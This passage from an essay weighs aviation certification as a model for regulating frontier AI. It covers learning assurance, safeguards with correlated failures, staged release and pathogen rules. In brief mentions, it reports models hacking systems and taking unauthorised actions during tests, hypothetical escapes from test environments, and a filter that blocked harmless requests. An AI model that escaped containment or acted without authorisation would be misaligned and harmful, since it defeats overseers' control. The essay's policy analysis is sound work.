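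That undermines the usual way of checking software, in which engineers trace each piece of code back to a written requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, acknowledges that nobody can do this for a network with thousands of weights. The agency expects its general regulations to be adequate, because they only require equipment to do its job without creating unacceptable hazards, but it considers its existing software guidance inadequate for learned systems. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page about its chief adviser on machine learning, states that the safety of these systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

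The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to write a replacement. It first classifies a system by how much authority it has.

| Level | What the system does | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information that has no link to decisions | People, without using the system directly |
| 1 | Gives a person information or suggestions | The person |
| 2 | Chooses and carries out some actions | The person or the system, while the person oversees it and can override it at any time |
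| 3 | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | The system, with remote human monitoring or none |

In March 2024, EASA published a concept paper describing what it calls learning assurance. This aims to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the system will work well enough on data it was not trained on.

For the runway camera, the manufacturer would first define who will use the system, for what task and in what conditions. It would turn those conditions into measurable ranges for factors such as brightness and the blur caused by a vibrating camera. It would then require the pictures to be accurate, traceable to their origin and representative of those ranges. It would collect and label them, and divide them into three independent sets for training, checks during development and the final test. After training and testing the network,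 the manufacturer would convert it into software for the aircraft's computer. In service, the system would have to detect inputs outside its approved ranges and record data for accident investigators.

The 2024 paper excludes reinforcement learning and covers only models that are frozen at approval, so a system may not keep learning in flight. For networks trained on labelled examples, EASA said it would at first accept nothing above assurance level C, which rules out software whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The limit for networks that learn from unlabelled data is level D.

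The FAA similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer can collect data in service and train a new version, but each version has to go through safety assurance again. The agency treats systems that learn in use as a research topic and suggests they may need new rules, such as recurrent certification. It wants to gain experience with low-risk uses first, including experimental aircraft and small drones.

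The industry is writing a common standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two standards bodies responsible, shows that the first edition will have much the same limits. It will cover only fixed models trained on labelled data, up to level C, and will leave out information security and human factors. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the two bodies hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

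Europe's binding rules are also unfinished. EASA proposed general requirements in November 2025, and the public comment period ended in March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September the agency had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the requirements to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) has also drafted guidance on reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, and took comments on it until August.

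This caution is typical of the industry. Will Hunt interviewed aviation experts for *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) and found that the industry had been slow to use AI for safety-critical functions. He saw little evidence that competition was lowering safety standards. But slow adoption also delays uses of machine learning that make flying safer. The FAA's roadmap gives the example of the newest collision avoidance standards, which use risk models developed through machine learning instead of rules written for particular scenarios.

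A frontier model has most of the features that aviation has so far excluded. Its developer trains it partly by reinforcement learning, it can act for long periods without a person approving each step, and nobody can trace its weights to written requirements. Its weights do usually stay fixed between updates, which meets one of aviation's conditions. Aviation's software rules would keep such a model out of any critical system on an aircraft, so applying the FAA's approach to AI cannot mean applying those rules.

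### 1. A defined use

An airliner carries people between airports, within limits on weight, speed and altitude that its manufacturer sets in advance. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends asking the maker of any AI system what task the system supports, what its limits are and what people should not use it for. The developer of a general-purpose model can list forbidden uses but cannot say much about the intended ones, because one customer may use the same model to draft a contract, diagnose a faulty boiler and plan an experiment. Without a defined set of uses, testers cannot choose a representative sample to test.

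A regulator can avoid this problem by defining the harm instead of the use. Reviewers can show that Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, raises novices' success at planning laboratory work by less than 5 percentage points, even though nobody can show that it is safe for every use. Amodei's plan takes this approach by limiting the tests to four kinds of danger.

The resulting permission gives less assurance than an aircraft's certificate. It would not mean that Heron gives sound medical advice, for example, so a company that built a medical product on it would need separate approval for that use. The first premise is false for general-purpose models, but mandatory review does not depend on it as long as nobody treats passing the review as a general guarantee of safety.

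### 2. Known ways of failing

An aircraft's safety assessment starts with a list of everything that could go wrong. A wheel brake, for instance, may fail when the pilot applies it, engage when the pilot has not, or pull to one side. Engineers can produce such a list because a brake does only one thing. The FAA warns that abnormal behaviour in learned systems "may not be identified, or even identifiable". A model that can write any text and operate any program has far more ways to go wrong than a brake.

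But engineers do not need to foresee every mistake if they can limit the consequences. EASA accepts in its concept paper that developers may never fully understand how a network works, and calls for other measures to deal with the remaining risk. A conventional program might compare the runway camera's output with the satellite position and warn the pilot if they disagree. Similarly, requiring a person's approval for every payment would prevent an AI agent from emptying a bank account on its own, whatever caused it to try.

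External limits work when the model acts through equipment that someone else controls. They do much less when the answer itself is dangerous, because only a filter can keep harmful instructions from the person who asked for them. The shortage of known failures is therefore most serious for misuse, and a regulator needs to test directly what the model knows.

Aviation's lists of hazards are also incomplete. Boeing's engineers assessed MCAS on the 737 MAX and still misjudged how it could fail. The FAA can refuse to certify a design that meets every requirement but has an unsafe feature. An AI regulator would need the same freedom to act on dangers that its tests did not cover.

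### 3. Separate parts

Engineers can test a hydraulic pump on a bench and then calculate how its failure would affect the aircraft. They cannot remove a neural network's knowledge of chemistry and test it alone, because many of the weights that store it also contribute to other tasks. Training a model to improve one ability can change another. The FAA describes the weights as "often inscrutable to human review".

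However, the service customers use adds filters, account checks, limits on tools and monitoring to the network, and engineers can test each addition separately. EASA divides aircraft systems in a similar way, applying learning assurance to the part that contains machine learning and established methods to everything else.

The same difficulty arises when the safeguards are also neural networks. Suppose a model complies with one dangerous request in 1,000, and a second model that checks its answers misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous answer gets through once in a million such requests. But if the two models learned from similar data, wording that gets past the first may also get past the second one time in ten. That would let a dangerous answer through once in 10,000 requests, a hundred times as often.

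The premise therefore holds for much of the service but not for the model itself. A developer that relies on several safeguards should have to test them together against the same attacks, because multiplying their separate failure rates could be badly misleading.

### 4. Experience that predicts

An airliner type may stay in production for decades, so faults found in the first aircraft help protect passengers on later ones. Frontier models are often replaced within months. The FAA sees frequent updates to a learned system as both an opportunity, because data from use can quickly reveal faults, and a problem, because someone has to assure the safety of every version.

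Chatbots can produce plenty of operating data. One that handles a billion conversations a day will have handled 120 billion in four months, far more use than any aircraft type ever gets. If it had not caused a certain failure in any of them, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 40 billion, but only for the same model in similar use. If only a lack of knowledge had kept the model from helping someone make a virus, its record would not show whether a successor with that knowledge would help.

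Some harms also take longer to appear than a model stays on the market. Suppose a group needs nine months to turn a model's advice into an attack, and the developer releases a new model every four months. The developer will have released two more models before anyone sees the attack.

Before releasing a new model, AI developers can run it on a large sample of the old model's real conversations, subject to privacy rules, and compare the answers. Aircraft manufacturers lack this advantage because they cannot repeat past flights with a new design. Comparing answers would reveal many ordinary faults, such as worse medical advice, but not what people will attempt once they learn that the new model can do more.

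Service experience is good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about new abilities. ETOPS could rely on service experience because an engine does much the same work far from an airport as near one. For AI, each significant increase in capability needs new tests, however good the previous model's record was.

### 5. Where the danger begins

Unlike an airliner, which cannot crash if it never leaves the factory, an AI model can attack computers before it has any customers. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test, so a review between testing and release would have come too late to prevent this. The 19 unauthorised actions in the British institute's tests occurred during the kind of evaluation that a mandatory review would require.

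These incidents show that a law should treat testing as a hazardous activity, not that testing is a mistake. Aviation law already takes this approach. A prototype needs an experimental certificate before it flies, and federal rules confine flight tests to open water or thinly populated areas with little air traffic. The manufacturer has to keep other people out of danger during the tests, but it does not have to prove beforehand that the prototype meets the standards for an airliner, because the purpose of the flights is to produce that evidence.

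An early check on an AI model would have to work the same way. Nobody can know before testing whether the model is safe, so the reviewer would examine the containment instead. The table lists what could go wrong at each stage and what someone could check in advance.

| Stage | Possible harm | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Thieves copy the weights, or the model gets out of its training environment | Security and isolation of the computers |
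| Dangerous-capability tests | The model attacks real systems | Whether the test network has any route to the outside |
| Internal deployment | The model damages systems or secretly interferes with research | Early test results, monitoring and limits on access |
| Release to customers | Criminals misuse it, or mistakes affect many people | The full pass standard |
| Publication of the weights | Anyone can remove the safeguards | Tests of copies retrained to be dangerous |

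Internal deployment is the hardest stage to regulate. A company that gains enough from using a model in its own research could avoid a pre-release review by postponing release indefinitely. A government inspection before internal use would cover such models, but it would also show officials a company's most valuable secrets and delay work that may never lead to a product.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the early checks short and reserve the long trials for release. An inspector could determine within days whether a test network is sealed, while a trial with novices takes weeks. The first check would then come earlier than it does under most release laws, which is closer to how aviation treats prototypes than a single test before launch would be.

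### 6. Accident and attack

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to equipment that fails by chance and doesn't account for people who try to cause failures. A hijacker has to board each aircraft separately, but a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards works on every copy of the model until the developer responds.

Aviation has to deal with deliberate harm too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required stronger cockpit doors, so protection against intruders became part of the design standard. Airports screen passengers, and authorities license pilots. An AI regulator could likewise set a standard for resisting attacks and require developers to check who uses the most dangerous functions. Anthropic similarly restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations.

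Defences against one threat can make another worse. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The strengthened door kept the captain from getting back in. AI filters involve a comparable trade-off, as Anthropic found when its new filter for Fable 5 also blocked many harmless programming requests.

Aviation's premise that accidents are the main hazard does not hold for frontier AI. The aviation sector's work on machine learning has so far offered little help with deliberate attacks. The first edition of ED-324 leaves out information security, although EUROCAE plans a separate report on it. The missing methods have to come from computer security, where testers imitate attackers and expect to repeat their tests as new attack techniques appear.

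### 7. Permission that the authority can withdraw

When the FAA grounds an aircraft type, it knows who operates each aircraft and can forbid them to fly. A model that runs only on its developer's computers can be even easier to withdraw. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer after a single letter. A shutdown would harm customers who depend on the model, so a regulator might require developers to keep an older approved version ready. A shutdown also can't take back a dangerous answer that someone has already received.

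The premise fails once a developer publishes the weights. Suppose people have downloaded 50,000 copies, and websites and cloud companies cooperate to remove 99 per cent of those copies. The remaining 500 work as well as before, and each owner can make more. Theft of the weights has the same effect.

Publication also has benefits, because outside researchers can examine the model closely and small companies can use it without depending on a supplier that may raise its prices or close. A regulator could keep many of these benefits by requiring a separate, later permission for publication. The developer would first offer the model as a service for, say, six months, while reviewers watched for misuse and tested deliberately weakened copies. If a serious problem appeared, the developer could still switch the model off.

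This would be staged approval in which only the last step, publishing the weights, is irreversible. Because nobody could correct a mistake after that, the standard for publishing weights should be stricter than for selling access to the same model.

### 8. Shared interests and visible accidents

A crash kills an airline's customers and damages the manufacturer's sales, so companies have strong reasons of their own to prevent one. The 737 MAX shows that schedule and cost pressures can still outweigh those reasons. With AI, the interests of the company and the public are further apart. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model, and investigators may not discover that the attacker used it. Customers also sometimes want the same ability that makes a model dangerous. For example, defenders and attackers can both use a model that finds flaws in software.

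Hunt's finding about competition comes from an industry that had been under strict safety regulation for decades. It suggests that regulation and competition can coexist, but not that AI companies would behave the same way without such rules.

The visibility of accidents matters as much as incentives. An airliner crash leaves wreckage, flight recorders and a list of passengers. Under international rules, the country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, may take part. The investigation is meant to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. In the United States, the investigators work for an agency independent of the FAA, so they can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer.

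The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and Amodei's June plan would require prompt reports in its four areas of danger, but neither creates an independent investigator. In one respect, AI incidents could be easier to investigate than plane crashes, which investigators cannot repeat with the same aircraft. If a company keeps the weights and the full record of a conversation, investigators can run the same model on the same input thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. They could not do this for a private copy of a published model whose owner keeps no records.

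### Learning without decades of crashes

Many aviation rules were written after fatal accidents. In 1954 two Comet airliners, the first passenger jets, broke up in the air. Investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside. The metal cracked after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, and manufacturers took metal fatigue far more seriously from then on. In 1956, 128 people died when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, and in 1958 Congress created the agency that became the FAA.

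Each of these disasters was terrible but limited, and the industry survived to apply the lesson. A regulator cannot plan to learn this way from an engineered pandemic, so it needs a source of information that does not depend on catastrophe.

Near misses are the most promising source of cases to investigate. Suppose AI models escape their test environments 40 times a year, and one escape in 200 causes grave damage. A regulator that investigated only the escapes that caused grave damage would wait five years, on average, for its first case, but it would have 40 cases in the first year if it investigated every escape. Aviation has used near misses in this way since 1976, when NASA began to collect confidential reports from pilots and others. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

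An AI version would need similar protection for employees, and a way to share technical details with other developers without helping attackers. It could also treat the 2026 break-ins like crashes, with a public report on what the model did, which barrier failed and what every developer should change.

Deliberate experiments can supply more evidence. The Comet investigators destroyed a fuselage on the ground to understand failures in the air. AI evaluators can let a model attack an imitation company, or hide a harmful goal in a model and see whether another team finds it. Such experiments do far less harm than a disaster, but somebody has to think of the failure first. Near misses can reveal failures nobody had thought of, so a regulator needs both. Even then, the first warning of a new danger could be a serious accident, which is a reason to require more caution from AI developers than aviation's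 pioneers had to show.

### Nuclear materials and pathogens

Some people think aviation is the wrong comparison. Amodei himself expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity and not only to public safety. He thinks this could happen fairly soon and would justify stricter measures than those he proposed in June. His example is biology, where attackers may have a strong advantage over defenders.

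The rules for nuclear materials and pathogens control possession, whether or not anyone plans to sell anything. Such rules suit an AI model that is dangerous inside the laboratory. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that almost certainly came from a laboratory in her building, and a review before sale would not have protected her. In the United States, a laboratory that holds anthrax bacteria must register with the federal government, let officials vet the people who have access, and report any theft, loss or release.

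AI models are harder to track than nuclear materials, which limits the comparison. Plutonium is scarce and inspectors can weigh it. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors look for missing quantities of that size. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors could not detect the copy by looking for something missing. The specialised chips used for training are a closer equivalent of plutonium because inspectors can count them, although a given number of chips produces a more capable model every year.

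Pathogens are a better match, because a stolen sample can be grown into more, just as a stolen model file can be copied. But pathogen rules depend on a list of known organisms, while part of the worry about frontier models is that they may have abilities nobody has listed. The rules also have no procedure for deciding whether a product is safe enough to release to a billion customers. For that decision, a regulator needs something like aviation's tests and pass standards.

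Pathogen rules are therefore a guide to protecting a model's weights and containing it during training and tests, while aviation is a guide to deciding whether to release it. The two differ on how to treat a model that fails the release test but is extremely useful to its developer's researchers. An aircraft that cannot be certified is usually scrapped or put in a museum, but a licensed laboratory may keep a dangerous organism for decades if it accepts regular inspections and can account for everyone with access. An AI company will probably want to keep its model too, and the laboratory's licence is the better guide to the conditions for doing so.
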